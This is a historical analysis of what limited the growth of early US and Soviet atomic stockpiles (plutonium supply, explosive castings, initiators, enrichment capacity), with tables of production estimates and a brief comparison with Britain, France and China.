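The new designs soon replaced the old ones. Los Alamos stopped making the old cores even before Zebra exploded. The Mark IV, the first mass-produced atomic bomb, incorporated the improvements. It was produced from March 1949 to April 1951 and reached the stockpile about ten months after the last Sandstone test.

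### Less plutonium in each bomb, or more reactors

In the formula for the number of bombs, (*M* − *C*) ÷ *m*, a new reactor increases *M*, the plutonium produced. A design that uses less plutonium reduces *m*, the amount in each bomb.

After wartime use and tests, about 245 kg of Hanford's plutonium remained at the end of 1946, enough for about 40 Nagasaki-type cores. With a hypothetical new design that needed half as much plutonium, the same 245 kg would have been enough for 79 bombs. Building that many with the old design would have required another 245 kg. Hanford's H reactor could produce that much in a little under two years at its design power, but it did not start up until October 1949, so the extra plutonium would not have been ready until late 1951 at the earliest.

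The design change works sooner than a new reactor because it applies to plutonium that already exists, while a reactor adds only what it makes after it starts up. A better design also makes it worthwhile to reuse the plutonium in old cores, which probably explains some of the 280 retirements in 1950 and 1951. Once the new reactor starts, the two gains multiply. At design power, H could make enough plutonium each year for about 21 Nagasaki-type cores, or for 42 cores that needed half as much.

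The dates of the decisions support the same conclusion. Truman authorised Sandstone in June 1947, only a few months after the Commission ordered H. The Mark IV went into production seven months before H started up, and perhaps a year before H's first plutonium was ready for use. But new designs did not always arrive quickly. Composite cores took more than two years to reach the stockpile after the discussions of July 1945, nearly as long as the Commission took to build H.

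Using uranium to save plutonium also works only as long as there is enough uranium. About 1,032 kg of HEU remained at the end of 1946, not counting the 64 kg used in the Hiroshima bomb. This was 4.2 times the remaining plutonium, so plutonium would have limited the number of composite cores unless each core used more than about four times as much uranium as plutonium. Wellerstein reached a similar result when he calculated how many bombs various mixtures would have allowed. Most mixtures left so much spare uranium that he could treat the supply as unlimited, and uranium ran short only in mixtures with very little plutonium.

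If the two materials had been kept in separate bombs, the plutonium would have supplied about 40 bombs and the uranium 16, for a total of 56. Composite cores, each with half as much plutonium, would have allowed 79, with uranium left over in most of Wellerstein's mixtures. These figures are upper limits, and the actual stockpile in mid-1947 was 13.

### The enrichment expansion

Oak Ridge's wartime plants met the demand for HEU in the late 1940s. K-27, an addition to K-25, was in full operation by February 1946, and in 1947 the diffusion plants began enriching uranium to more than 90 percent on their own. They did so more cheaply than Y-12, which stopped making HEU that year. For the next three years, output of uranium enriched to between 90 and 96 percent was about 1.4 to 1.7 tonnes a year.

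The expansion began in March 1949, before the Soviet test, when the Commission approved K-29, another building at Oak Ridge, because of rising demand and concern about sabotage. After the Korean War broke out, it approved two more, K-31 and K-33. It also decided to build plants elsewhere, partly so that a single attack could not destroy all the country's enrichment capacity.

Construction of a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, began in 1951, and the plant started producing in 1952, before it was complete. A plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, followed, and *Highly Enriched Uranium* dates the start of its construction to 1952 in one chapter and 1953 in another. The first Portsmouth building began production in September 1954, and the last two reached full operation in November 1955 and February 1956.

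The table shows the output, in tonnes, of uranium enriched to between 90 and 96 percent. The Department's history lists less enriched HEU separately, and much of that went back into the plants.

| Year | Oak Ridge | Portsmouth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 1.6 | – | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 1.7 | – | 1.7 |
| 1951 | 1.1 | – | 1.1 |
| 1952 | 4.2 | – | 4.2 |
| 1953 | 7.3 | – | 7.3 |
| 1954 | 14.3 | – | 14.3 |
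| 1955 | 17.4 | – | 17.4 |
| 1956 | 23.1 | 7.6 | 30.7 |
| 1957 | 16.2 | 27.1 | 43.4 |
| 1961 | 36.4 | 42.7 | 79.0 |

HEU output fell by about a third in 1951, while the government was trying to increase it. New buildings may have been part of the cause, because a diffusion plant has to fill with uranium before it can deliver any, and the Department counts HEU as produced only when it leaves the plant. Output then nearly quadrupled in 1952. If the Department's years ended in June, Paducah had hardly started by then, and most of the increase must have come from Oak Ridge.

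Paducah does not appear in the table because it never made HEU. It raised the uranium-235 content of natural uranium only to about 1 percent and sent the product to Oak Ridge and Portsmouth, which then did not have to do that part of the separative work. A ton of uranium at 1 percent contains about 40 percent more uranium-235 than a ton of natural uranium. All three plants used the same process, so their electricity use roughly shows how the work was divided. At full power they could draw a total of 7,405 MW, of which Paducah accounted for 3,040 MW, or 41 percent.

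The yearly figures are much better than what was available before, but the Department has had to revise them. In 1994 it estimated that the United States had produced 994 tonnes of HEU, but that figure left out Y-12 and Oak Ridge's less enriched HEU from before 1955, among other things. The later history raised the total to 1,045 tonnes. The 51-tonne correction is larger than the output listed for 1945 to 1954.

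In 1955 Oak Ridge produced 17.4 tonnes of uranium enriched to 90 to 96 percent, ten times as much as in 1950. This was more than six times the mass of plutonium that Hanford and Savannah River could make in a year at their design power. Some of this highly enriched uranium (HEU) was for naval reactors and the production reactors at Savannah River rather than bombs. Output kept rising until 1961. In 1964 the United States stopped making HEU for weapons because it had enough.

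## Which shortage held the American stockpile back, year by year

At the end of April 1947 the United States had 278 kg of plutonium left, enough for about 45 Nagasaki-type cores, but the official stockpile that June was 13 bombs. Thirteen such cores contain about 81 kg, so nearly 200 kg, about 70 percent of the plutonium, was not in any finished bomb.

According to Norris and colleagues, the 13 included at least nine bombs from before July 1946, and the first Mark III, the production version of the Nagasaki bomb, joined them in April 1947. If so, the stockpile probably gained no bombs between July 1946 and March 1947. Something other than plutonium must have been short, because Hanford separated about 97 kg of plutonium in those nine months, enough for nearly 16 cores, and the Bikini tests used only two cores' worth.

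### What the Commission told Truman

Hewlett and Duncan describe a White House meeting on 3 April 1947 at which David Lilienthal, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, and his fellow commissioners gave Truman a short report on the state of the programme. Truman read that the supply of bombs was very small, but the Commission had left the number blank because it thought the figure too secret to put on paper. Lilienthal told him the number aloud. It covered bombs "for which all necessary parts are available", and none of them was assembled. The civilian teams that used to assemble bombs had broken up, and the Army had not finished training replacements.

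The report then listed the Commission's other problems. Stocks of certain critical bomb parts were dangerously small, the Hanford reactors were in a precarious state, and uranium ore was short. The shortage of parts limited how many bombs the country had that spring, while the trouble with the reactors and the ore threatened the supply in later years.

Lilienthal probably gave the number as seven, an estimate based on the historian David Rosenberg's 1982 article *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950*. That is two fewer than the nine bombs of June 1946. The two bombs that the United States exploded at Bikini that July did not come out of the nine if the official figures are right, because those figures show four bombs built in the following year and none retired, for a total of 13. Two of the nine may instead have lacked a usable part in April 1947, most likely an initiator, because initiators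 wore out.

The official count of 13 bombs included those stored as parts, so the shortage of assembly crews cannot explain why the stockpile was so small. The shortage did affect how many bombs the country could have used at short notice. General Groves, who by then sat on the armed services' committee for dealing with the Commission, insisted that an Army battalion had been ready to assemble the explosive charges since December 1946. But that November Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, wrote that the bombs were still closer to laboratory devices than to production models, and that assembling and testing them depended more on scientists than on technicians with checklists.

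Assembly crews were still scarce in April 1948. That month Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, warned against sending every crew to the Pacific for the Sandstone tests, because an attack on the ships could leave the country unable to assemble its bombs. The commissioners and the military discussed postponing the tests for a few minutes.

### Castings and initiators

James McCormack, the general in charge of the Commission's weapons work, visited Los Alamos in early April 1947 and reported on April 12 that the most critical shortages were in explosive castings and initiators. The castings were the shaped blocks of conventional explosive that compressed the core. Los Alamos had handed their production to a Navy test station at Inyokern, California, which made acceptable ones only after months of failure. Groves had approved extra facilities there in October 1946, but six months later construction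 had not begun, and McCormack did not expect them to add to production before April 1948.

On 25 April 1947 technicians assembled the first of the new castings from Inyokern. Norris and colleagues also date the first acceptable castings to April, the month in which the first Mark III entered the stockpile. Bombs began to arrive as soon as good castings did, which strongly suggests that a shortage of good castings had been holding the stockpile back. But the new castings solved only the problem of quality. The additional facilities were still a year away, and only about four new bombs had entered the stockpile by the end of June. For the rest of 1947 Los Alamos tested whether castings from Inyokern would behave like its own.

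Unlike plutonium, initiators could not be stored for long. They depended on polonium-210, which has a half-life of 138 days, so only about 16 percent is left after a year. A country that stopped making initiators would eventually have no working bombs, however much plutonium it had. Some of the initiators made in 1947 must therefore have replaced old ones rather than gone into new bombs.

The Monsanto Chemical Company made the initiators in temporary buildings in Dayton, Ohio, which had been adequate for the few bombs of 1945 but not for regular production. In March 1947 the Commission approved double shifts to speed up construction of a permanent plant at nearby Miamisburg. McCormack suspected that the plant's elaborate underground design was causing delays, but he thought it was too late to change it. Until the plant was ready, Dayton and Los Alamos had to make what initiators they could.

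The polonium came from the Hanford reactors. In October 1947 Walter Williams, the Commission's director of production, argued that at least one reactor had to be running at all times to supply it, and gave this as the main reason to build replacements close to the old ones. If all three reactors had failed, the supply of new plutonium would have stopped, and without fresh polonium the bombs the country already had could have become unusable within a year or two.

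The loss of people made both shortages worse. Most of the well-known scientists had left Los Alamos soon after the war. They had built a handful of bombs largely by trial and error, and left behind thousands of detailed reports but no production lines or operating manuals. Hewlett and Duncan write that so few units had been made that nobody could be sure the processes were reproducible. The remaining technicians had to learn to make the same parts again, and then to make them in quantity.

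### Other explanations for the unused plutonium

A small part of the missing plutonium was on its way to Los Alamos or waiting to enter the inventory there. At the rate of early 1947, ten days' output was about 3 kg. For all 197 kg to have been in transit or waiting, Los Alamos would have had to leave untouched everything Hanford had separated since early January 1946, almost 16 months' output.

Work inside Los Alamos could have tied up more plutonium. The laboratory still purified the plutonium and shaped the metal itself, in temporary facilities, and in the summer of 1947 the division responsible had to set aside most of its research to keep up with demand from the stockpile and the coming tests. A backlog may well have formed, but it would have come from a shortage of staff and workshops, and more plutonium from Hanford would only have added to it.

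Errors in Wellerstein's reconstruction are an even less likely explanation. Thirteen bombs and four explosions account for about 105 kg of plutonium, so his total of 302 kg would have to be almost three times too high. An error that large is very unlikely, because Hanford's shipping documents broadly match his figures for early 1947.

The possibility that Los Alamos was holding plutonium back for better bombs is harder to rule out. Its scientists had been considering composite cores since 1945, and they would have had good reason not to put scarce plutonium into a design they expected to replace. But McCormack wanted Los Alamos to make castings and initiators as an emergency measure, even if this delayed research. He would have had little reason to want this if the laboratory was deliberately waiting for new cores. Los Alamos may have set some plutonium aside, but this was probably not the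 main reason there were so few bombs.

The number of cores also grew faster than new plutonium could explain. Chuck Hansen counted 50 cores in January 1948, 37 more than the number of bombs six months earlier. At about 9 kg a month, Hanford would have separated only 54 kg in that time, enough for nine Nagasaki-type cores or 17 with half as much plutonium. So either Los Alamos made many of the 37 from plutonium it already had, or some of them had existed in mid-1947 without the other parts needed for a bomb. Either way, something other than plutonium had limited the stockpile.

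### From laboratory to factory

Bradbury wanted Los Alamos to go back to research and leave production to others. The first step was a branch of the laboratory at Sandia, a base on the edge of Albuquerque, which in April 1947 consisted mainly of a dozen ramshackle wooden buildings. Its staff sorted through components left over from the war, wrote engineering manuals, and built full-scale mock-ups to give manufacturers accurate specifications. At the same time, they had to train military crews and work on new bombs.

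The Commission moved the rest of the work to permanent plants. The plant at Miamisburg, later known as Mound, took over initiators. Burlington, a wartime ordnance plant in Iowa, made explosive charges and assembled bombs. McCormack's staff had begun to look at it in April 1947. Bendix ran a plant at Kansas City that made mechanical and electrical parts. Hanford began turning its plutonium into metal and shaping it for weapons, which relieved Los Alamos of one of its most awkward jobs. All four plants were at work by the end of 1949.

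The number of bombs built rose from 43 in the official year 1948 to 123 in 1949 and 264 in 1950. Better production must have helped, but the timing suggests it was only part of the reason. In May 1949 Mervin Kelly, an engineer and executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, told the Commission that much of Sandia's output was amateurish, and that a good industrial contractor would need a year to bring it up to the standard of Los Alamos. The Commission announced negotiations with such a contractor, Western Electric, only in July, and by then the stockpile had reached about 170.

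The factories also had to make a different bomb from the one they had prepared for. In May 1948 Bradbury said that Sandstone had made virtually every component of the existing bombs obsolete. Many would have to go back to Sandia for modification.

### Whether the military wanted more

A low stockpile could also reflect low demand. In April 1947 the service secretaries and the Joint Chiefs called the supply inadequate, so by then the government wanted more bombs than it had. That September Groves told the Commission that ten times as many bombs would be desirable, but he suggested keeping weapon requirements to a minimum until the Redox process could stop the waste of uranium. The Commission did not take this advice. It is much less clear that anyone was pressing for more bombs in 1946, when the Army was running Hanford without a national policy to follow.

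Money was tighter in the late 1940s than later. Norris and colleagues put average spending on warheads, in 1986 prices, at $3.9 billion a year under Truman and $7.9 billion under Eisenhower. Truman's average includes the start of the expansion in the early 1950s, so spending before then was presumably lower. But the parts shortage of 1947 was not very expensive to fix. McCormack was trying to get another $684,000 to bring forward the new facilities at Inyokern, while the new construction at Hanford was a $100 million project. Truman's limits on the defence budget may have increased the demand for bombs. James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, saw bombs as a way to get the most defence out of limited resources.

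In early 1949, as the Commission changed over to the Sandstone designs, it found that it could make more bombs than the Joint Chiefs' schedule of late 1947 called for. If it had stopped at that schedule, the official requirement would have limited the stockpile. But the armed services were already asking for a substantial increase, and in May they sent the Commission a higher requirement.

In June, Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, explained what this would take. He could meet the existing requirement with four reactors, the three old ones and the new H. The higher requirement would need a separate water plant, so that the DR reactor could run alongside the others, and another enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, at a cost of at least $230 million. This is the best direct evidence that fissile material had become the binding constraint by mid-1949. Two years earlier the list of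 urgent purchases had included castings and initiators, but now getting more bombs meant making more plutonium and enriched uranium.

The requirements are poor evidence of how many bombs the services would have wanted if supply had been unlimited. In spring 1949 the officers who drew them up toured the plants to find out how much the plants could produce, and based the requirements on that. Senator McMahon complained in July that earlier requirements had "merely reflected an estimate" of what the Commission could make. A requirement based on capacity will always appear limited by capacity. Lilienthal objected that the Commission could not judge the numbers without knowing the war plans behind them. At the end of July Truman ordered a review by a committee that included the Secretaries of State and Defense.

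### When material became the limit

Comparing the stockpile with the plutonium supply shows roughly when the limit changed. The table below gives the core-equivalents left after the explosions of 1945 and 1946. The figures up to April 1947 come from Wellerstein. The later ones are inferences that assume 9 kg a month until mid-1948 and then 20 kg a month, the output of the three wartime reactors at full design power. They leave out the H reactor, whose plutonium had hardly begun to arrive by mid-1950, and the small amount used at Sandstone.

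| Mid-year | Plutonium left (kg) | Core-equivalents | Official stockpile | Bombs per core-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 187 | 30 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 1947 | 296 | 48 | 13 | 0.3 |
| 1948 | 404 | 65 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 1949 | 644 | 104 | 170 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 884 | 143 | 299 | 2.1 |

In 1946 and 1947 the United States had only about a third as many bombs as its plutonium allowed, even with the wartime design. More plutonium would not have helped, and the shortage of castings and initiators best explains why the stockpile grew by only four bombs between those years. The shortage is a weaker explanation for why there were only nine bombs in June 1946, because McCormack's evidence dates from April 1947 and the government may not have wanted many more.

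The stockpile then nearly quadrupled, from 13 bombs in mid-1947 to 50 in mid-1948, while Hanford's output hardly changed. Most of the growth came from finishing bombs with existing plutonium once the other parts were available. Composite cores reduced the plutonium needed per bomb but were not essential, since 50 Nagasaki-type cores would have needed only about 310 of the 404 kg.

By 1949 the United States had more bombs than it could have made from its plutonium at 6.2 kg each. For all 299 bombs of mid-1950 to have Nagasaki-type cores, Hanford would have had to average about 60 kg a month over the previous two years, three times what the wartime reactors could make at design power, so the conclusion holds even if the table is wrong by a large margin. The stockpile grew by 249 bombs between 1948 and 1950, while Nagasaki-type cores would have allowed an increase of at most about 93. At least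 156 of the new bombs, or more than 60 percent, therefore depended on designs that used less plutonium or none.

Plutonium left over from earlier years also contributed to the stockpile's growth from 1948 to 1950. If nine of the 50 bombs of mid-1948 had Nagasaki-type cores and the other 41 had composite cores with half as much plutonium, they contained about 183 kg. This would have left about 220 kg for later bombs, while Hanford could add at most 480 kg in the next two years. Nearly a third of the plutonium available for the growth would then have come from stock. The figure of half is an assumption, but any large saving of plutonium in the composite cores gives a similar result.

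New plants became the main cause of growth in 1952, a little later than the decisions to build them might suggest. The stockpile rose by 139 weapons in 1951, even though output of weapons-grade uranium fell by a third. Most of that growth probably still came from better designs, old stocks and the first full year of plutonium from the H reactor. In 1952 uranium output nearly quadrupled and the stockpile grew by 403 weapons. This fits the schedule for the K-29 building at Oak Ridge, which was due to start producing in mid-1951.

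From 1950 to 1955 the stockpile grew about eightfold, while the output of weapons-grade uranium grew about tenfold. Hanford's design capacity rose by less than half between the end of 1950 and the end of 1952, and the two large K reactors started up too late to contribute much by mid-1955. Running the older reactors at higher power added to the supply, as did the first plutonium from Savannah River, but enriched uranium probably contributed more to the stockpile's growth than new reactors did.

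Even then, bomb production did not follow the supply of material exactly. The United States built 644 bombs in 1952 but only 345 in 1953, although uranium output rose by nearly three-quarters. Much of the difference arose because it withdrew 241 old bombs in 1952 and only 17 in 1953, and rebuilding them would have counted as production. After retirements, the stockpile still grew by less in 1953 (328 bombs) than in 1952 (403), but this drop was much smaller than the drop in production.

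## The Soviet stockpile after August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, RDS-1, on 29 August 1949. It was nearly a copy of the Nagasaki bomb, whose design Soviet spies had obtained, and it had about the same yield, 22 kilotons. In 1947 the United States had far more plutonium than it had put into bombs. The Soviet Union started with very little, and until the end of 1951 it seems to have put nearly all its plutonium into bombs.

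### One reactor and its leaks

Russia has never published how much plutonium the Soviet Union made for weapons. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, estimates each reactor's output from memoirs and released government papers. The figures for 1948 and 1949 come from the government papers, including a March 1951 report to Stalin from Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the atomic project. Most of the later figures are Diakov's estimates, based on the power of the reactors and how long they ran.

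The first Soviet production reactor, known as A, was at Mayak, a secret site in the Urals that the government had decided in December 1945 to build. It started a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and on 22 June reached its design power of 100 MW, two-fifths the power of a wartime Hanford reactor. At that power it made about 0.1 kg of plutonium a day, or 3 kg a month, so making enough for a Nagasaki-type core would take about two months.

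Filling the reactor took at least 120 tons of uranium, and the Soviet Union had mined only 7 tons in 1945. According to *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project* (Chernyshev, 2025), a history by a member of the laboratory that designed the Soviet bombs, Soviet teams took 35 tons of uranium metal and 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany. This was enough for 150 to 200 tons of metal, which would have filled the reactor about once. Chernyshev writes that an earlier decision to build the bomb would hardly have saved time, because there was no uranium to build it with. By 1949 the shortage had eased, and the Soviet Union's uranium supply for that year was 86 percent of the American figure. Its accumulated supply was still only a quarter of the American one, and nearly three-quarters of the Soviet total had come from abroad.

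Reactor A soon began to leak. The aluminium tubes that carried its cooling water corroded, the uranium inside swelled, and water got into the graphite. After each leak the operators stopped the reactor for up to ten hours to dry it out. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the operators shut it down to replace all the tubes, and it did not run again until 26 March.

At the expected rate of 0.1 kg a day, reactor A would have made about 19 kg between reaching full power and the end of 1948, but it made 16.5 kg. The same rate would have yielded 36.5 kg in 1949, but the reactor made 19 kg, an average of 1.6 kg a month. The long shutdown accounts for less than half of that year's shortfall. Even if all 19 kg formed after the restart, the reactor was then producing only about two-thirds of what its designers had expected.

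Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wanted to get more plutonium from the reactor. In April 1949, two weeks after the restart, he proposed running it at 170 to 190 MW in winter and 140 to 150 MW in summer, when the cooling water was warmer. That could raise output to as much as 140 grams a day, although judging by the total for 1949, the gain seems to have come later. He also proposed leaving the fuel in the reactor for longer. Each ton of uranium would then yield more plutonium, and although it would be less pure, the bomb designers found that they could accept this. In the early 1950s Mayak got about 170 grams from a ton of fuel, compared with 100 grams at first.

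The pressure for output also harmed workers. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of people received very high doses of radiation during plutonium production, half of them girls and young women. Diakov writes that the leaders of the Soviet project constantly demanded more output, whereas the American Army had cut Hanford's output after the war to make its reactors last.

### How much plutonium was left after the test

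After the test, the Soviet Union probably had enough separated plutonium for only one more bomb. This is inferred from when the fuel moved through Mayak, because the released production figures do not include a stock for the end of August.

Fuel spent about 100 days in the reactor and another 30 to 40 days cooling before the separation plant could process it. Fuel loaded when the reactor restarted on 26 March would not have been ready until the first half of August, and Mayak made the metal parts of the test core the same month. Nearly all the plutonium in the test must therefore have come from the reactor's first run, before the shutdown.

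The first reactor run at Mayak had produced 16.5 kg of plutonium by the end of 1948. In the early 1950s Mayak lost about 13 percent of its plutonium in the waste from separation. If it lost the same share in 1949, about 14.4 kg was usable. If the test used 6.2 kg, the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, about 8 kg was left, enough for one more core. A few more kilograms made in January 1949 would not have made it enough for two. Fuel in the reactor or still cooling held about another 10 kg, but most of that would not have been ready for months.

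The Americans had been in almost the same position. By the end of June 1945, two weeks before their first test, Hanford had separated 13.7 kg of plutonium. But Hanford's three reactors brought the total to 102 kg within six months of the test, while Mayak took about a year and a half to reach the same amount.

Chernyshev states that the Soviet Union had 19 kg of plutonium at the end of 1949. Reactor A made the same amount during that year, so he may have mistaken a year's production for the stock. The figure is also plausible as the stock. If plutonium took about four months to get from the reactor into a bomb, about 19 kg was available by the end of December, after subtracting losses and the plutonium used in the test. Either way, the country had enough for about three more bombs.

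He puts American production by the same date at 950 kg. The estimates used here for the wartime Hanford reactors imply a little under 800 kg, which is still more than 20 times the 35.5 kg that reactor A had made.

### More reactors at Mayak

On 25 September 1948, before the test and when A had been running for three months, the government decided to build three larger reactors, AV-1, AV-2 and AV-3. Each had a design power of 300 MW and could make about 100 kg of plutonium a year, nearly three times as much as A at its original power. The designers put a leak detector in every fuel channel, which let the operators replace damaged tubes without stopping the reactor.

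AV-1 started up in April 1950, 18 months after the decision, whereas the Commission's H reactor at Hanford had taken two and a half years. AV-2 followed in April 1951 and AV-3 in September 1952, four years after the order. In its first year at design power, each new reactor made about 260 grams a day, slightly more than the government had asked for.

Some of the new capacity was used to make materials other than plutonium for bombs. AV-3 also made tritium in its first years, and Diakov puts its plutonium output at only about 20 kg a year until 1956. OK-180, a reactor cooled with heavy water, started up in October 1951 and could make up to 32 kg of plutonium a year, but the operators switched it to other materials after about two years. Another small graphite reactor, AI, made tritium, and its plutonium did not go into weapons. Diakov gives its starting date as December 1951 in one place and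 December 1952 in another.

Total Soviet plutonium output rose from 19 kg in 1949 to 211 kg in 1951 and 339 kg in 1955. The 1955 figure was still less than the 460 kg a year that Hanford's five reactors could make at design power at the end of 1950. A second Soviet plutonium site, near Tomsk in Siberia, started its first reactor only in November 1955.

### From five bombs to 29

According to Russian accounts published since the Cold War, the weapons laboratory had completed a pilot series of five RDS-1 bombs by March 1950, and there were 29 bombs by the end of 1951. Serial production began only in December 1951.

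The first count is hard to reconcile with the plutonium supply. Six cores, five for the series and one for the test, would have needed 37 kg if each held as much plutonium as the Nagasaki bomb. Reactor A had made only 35.5 kg by the end of 1949, or about 31 kg after losses, which is enough for five cores. Plutonium that formed in 1950 could hardly have reached a bomb by March. The series may therefore have included the bomb exploded in August, or the laboratory may have finished the other parts of a bomb before it had a core.

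The second count, the yearly estimates of the Soviet stockpile by Norris and his colleagues at NRDC, fits the plutonium supply well. The table below compares the two. The usable total assumes that plutonium took four months to get from the reactor into a bomb, so it leaves out the last third of each year's production. It also deducts 13 percent for losses and 6.2 kg for the 1949 test, but nothing for later tests.

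| Year | Plutonium made (kg) | Usable by year's end (kg) | Core-equivalents | NRDC estimate of bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 19 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| 1950 | 69 | 65 | 10 | 5 |
| 1951 | 211 | 207 | 33 | 25 |
| 1952 | 307 | 446 | 72 | 50 |
| 1953 | 319 | 720 | 116 | 120 |
| 1954 | 294 | 983 | 159 | 150 |
| 1955 | 339 | 1,265 | 204 | 200 |

The total for 1952 is given here as 307 kg because the 207 kg in Diakov's table is a misprint: the table's entries for the separate reactors add up to 307. His figure for 1950 is also questionable. He writes that reactor A ran at about 180 MW from 1950 to 1954, which would have yielded 58 kg a year, but his table lists only 30 kg from it for 1950. The additional 28 kg would have been enough for about four more bombs.

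By the end of 1951, the Soviet Union had 29 bombs and had plutonium for about 33 Nagasaki-type cores, up to two of which may have been used in two tests that autumn. Assuming a delay of five months instead of four would lower the 33 to about 31. None of these adjustments leaves much plutonium unused. The Soviet Union seems to have made around 90 percent of its plutonium into bombs, compared with only about 30 percent for the United States in mid-1947.

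NRDC's figure of 25 bombs for 1951 is close to the Russian count of 29. Its figure of five for 1950 matches the pilot series of that March but is probably too low for the end of the year, when there was enough plutonium for about ten.

The estimates for 1953 to 1955 are within a few percent of the number of Nagasaki-type cores that the plutonium would have allowed. This match may be circular as evidence that plutonium limited the stockpile, because outsiders had no count of Soviet bombs for those years. If the estimates came from dividing a guess at plutonium production by the amount in a bomb, they would follow the plutonium supply whatever the real stockpile was. The count of 29 is much better evidence because it did not depend on such a calculation.

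### The first enrichment plant

Enriched uranium added little to the Soviet stockpile at first. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) traces the growth of the enrichment plants, again from scattered Russian publications, since the government released no totals. Construction of the first gaseous diffusion plant, D-1, also in the Urals, began in 1946. The government authorised the plant's start in May 1948, but it delivered its first product only in November 1949, three months after the test.

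That product was 75 percent uranium-235, and the bomb designers wanted 90 percent. Another plant had to finish the enrichment by the electromagnetic method, much as Y-12 had done for K-25 at Oak Ridge. The Soviet electromagnetic plant did not open until late 1950, so for the first year the Soviet Union had no large plant that could bring the diffusion plant's product up to weapons grade.

D-1 initially made about 0.18 kg a day of uranium enriched to 75 percent. At that rate, a year's output would be 65 kg, which contains as much uranium-235 as 54 kg enriched to 90 percent. A single Hiroshima-type bomb would have taken more than a year's output. Oak Ridge made 1.7 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium in 1950, about 30 times D-1's initial annual rate.

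Chernyshev writes that by 1950 engineers had mastered the process at D-1 and could make tens of kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium. Podvig dates this to the end of 1952, after the plant had replaced and modernised its machines. The later date fits better with the use of the electromagnetic plant, which would hardly have been needed if D-1 had reached 90 percent on its own in 1950.

D-1 was too small to make even 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium a day. Podvig estimates its initial capacity at about 10,000 SWU a year, and his totals for the whole Soviet programme imply about 210 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. Making 1 kg a day would therefore have taken about 77,000 SWU a year, nearly eight times D-1's capacity. A second plant, D-3, raised the combined capacity to about 60,000 SWU a year in 1952 or 1953, enough for roughly 0.8 kg a day. The site could have passed 1 kg a day only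 when a third plant, D-4, opened in 1954. A separate enrichment plant at Tomsk had been running since July 1953.

### The mixed bomb of October 1951

On 18 October 1951 a Soviet bomber dropped RDS-3, a bomb with a composite core of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It yielded about 42 kilotons, nearly twice as much as the first test. Chernyshev writes that using enriched uranium let the country increase its arsenal severalfold in those years.

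This cannot have been true at first. Composite cores had helped the Americans because the United States had over four times as much HEU as plutonium. In 1951 the Soviet Union made about 184 kg of usable plutonium but, at D-1's initial capacity, only about 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Almost any mixture of the two would have used up the uranium first. If each kilogram of HEU had replaced a whole kilogram of plutonium, a generous assumption, a year's uranium would have saved enough plutonium for about eight more bombs.

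The balance changed over the next few years. The table gives the weapons-grade uranium that the Urals diffusion plants could have made at full capacity, using Podvig's estimates and 210 SWU per kilogram. It leaves out the Tomsk plant, whose early capacity he does not state, and the last of the Urals plants, which opened in stages from 1955.

| Year | Capacity (SWU a year) | HEU (kg a year) | Usable plutonium made (kg) | HEU per kg of plutonium |
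|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 10,000 | 50 | 184 | 0.3 |
| 1953 | 60,000 | 290 | 278 | 1.0 |
| 1954 | 160,000 | 760 | 256 | 3.0 |
| 1955 | 250,000 | 1,190 | 295 | 4.0 |

The yearly figures are upper limits for these plants, since some opened partway through a year. Even so, by 1955 the Soviet Union was approaching the ratio the United States had reached at the end of 1946. Composite cores could now add a great many bombs, and a version of RDS-3 had entered service with the long-range air force in 1953.

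This makes NRDC's estimate of 200 bombs for 1955 look low. The plutonium supply would have allowed that many even if the Soviet Union had used no uranium in its cores. Some HEU went into tests, including a thermonuclear test in 1953, and some was probably still moving through the plants. But the Soviet Union had built five enrichment plants and presumably meant to use the HEU they produced. Chernyshev's claim of a severalfold increase is more believable for the mid-1950s than for 1951.

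### Whether parts or assembly held the Soviets back

The stockpile probably stayed small in 1950 and 1951 because of a shortage of plutonium, not of other parts. On 3 March 1949, while reactor A was still shut down, the government ordered an assembly plant at KB-11, the weapons laboratory at Sarov, to build 20 RDS-1 bombs a year. That many Nagasaki-type cores would have needed 124 kg of plutonium a year. At its design power, A could make less than a third of that, even before losses. The planners must have been counting on the AV reactors, and a plant assembling bombs at the planned rate would have stood idle for much of 1950 for lack of plutonium.

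The plant was also late. Serial production began only in December 1951, nearly three years after the order, so most of the 29 bombs must have come from small batches built at the laboratory. KB-11 had few people to spare for this. In 1947 it employed 1,285 people, only 122 of them researchers, engineers or technicians, and from 1948 it was also supposed to be designing four other bombs. Los Alamos had faced the same conflict between research and production, but KB-11 had so little plutonium that even a slow workshop could nearly keep up with the supply.

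In 1952, assembly may have become a tighter limit than plutonium. That year's plutonium was enough for about 39 more Nagasaki-type cores, almost twice the 20 bombs a year that the assembly plant was supposed to build. Adding 20 bombs to the 29 in the stockpile in December 1951 gives 49, close to NRDC's estimate of 50 for the end of 1952. The match is only suggestive, because 50 is a round number and the plant may have expanded. If the estimate of 120 for 1953 is roughly correct, the plant or others like it were soon building far more than 20 a year.

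Low demand seems less likely to have limited the Soviet stockpile than the American one in 1946. Soviet leaders ordered three reactors before they had tested a bomb, and they set a production target for bombs while their only reactor was out of action.

### Britain, France and China

The stockpiles of later nuclear states also grew slowly at first. The table uses the official American totals and NRDC's estimates for the other countries. The American figures are for the middle of each year and the others are for calendar years, so the intervals are approximate.

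| Country | First test | One year later | Three years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 9 | 50 | 299 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 5 | 50 | 150 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| France | February 1960 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| China | October 1964 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

On these figures, none of the five had ten bombs a year after its first test. The estimates for Britain and China are mostly round numbers and could be far off. Britain would still have had fewer than ten bombs at several times its estimate, but China would have had ten at only twice its estimate.

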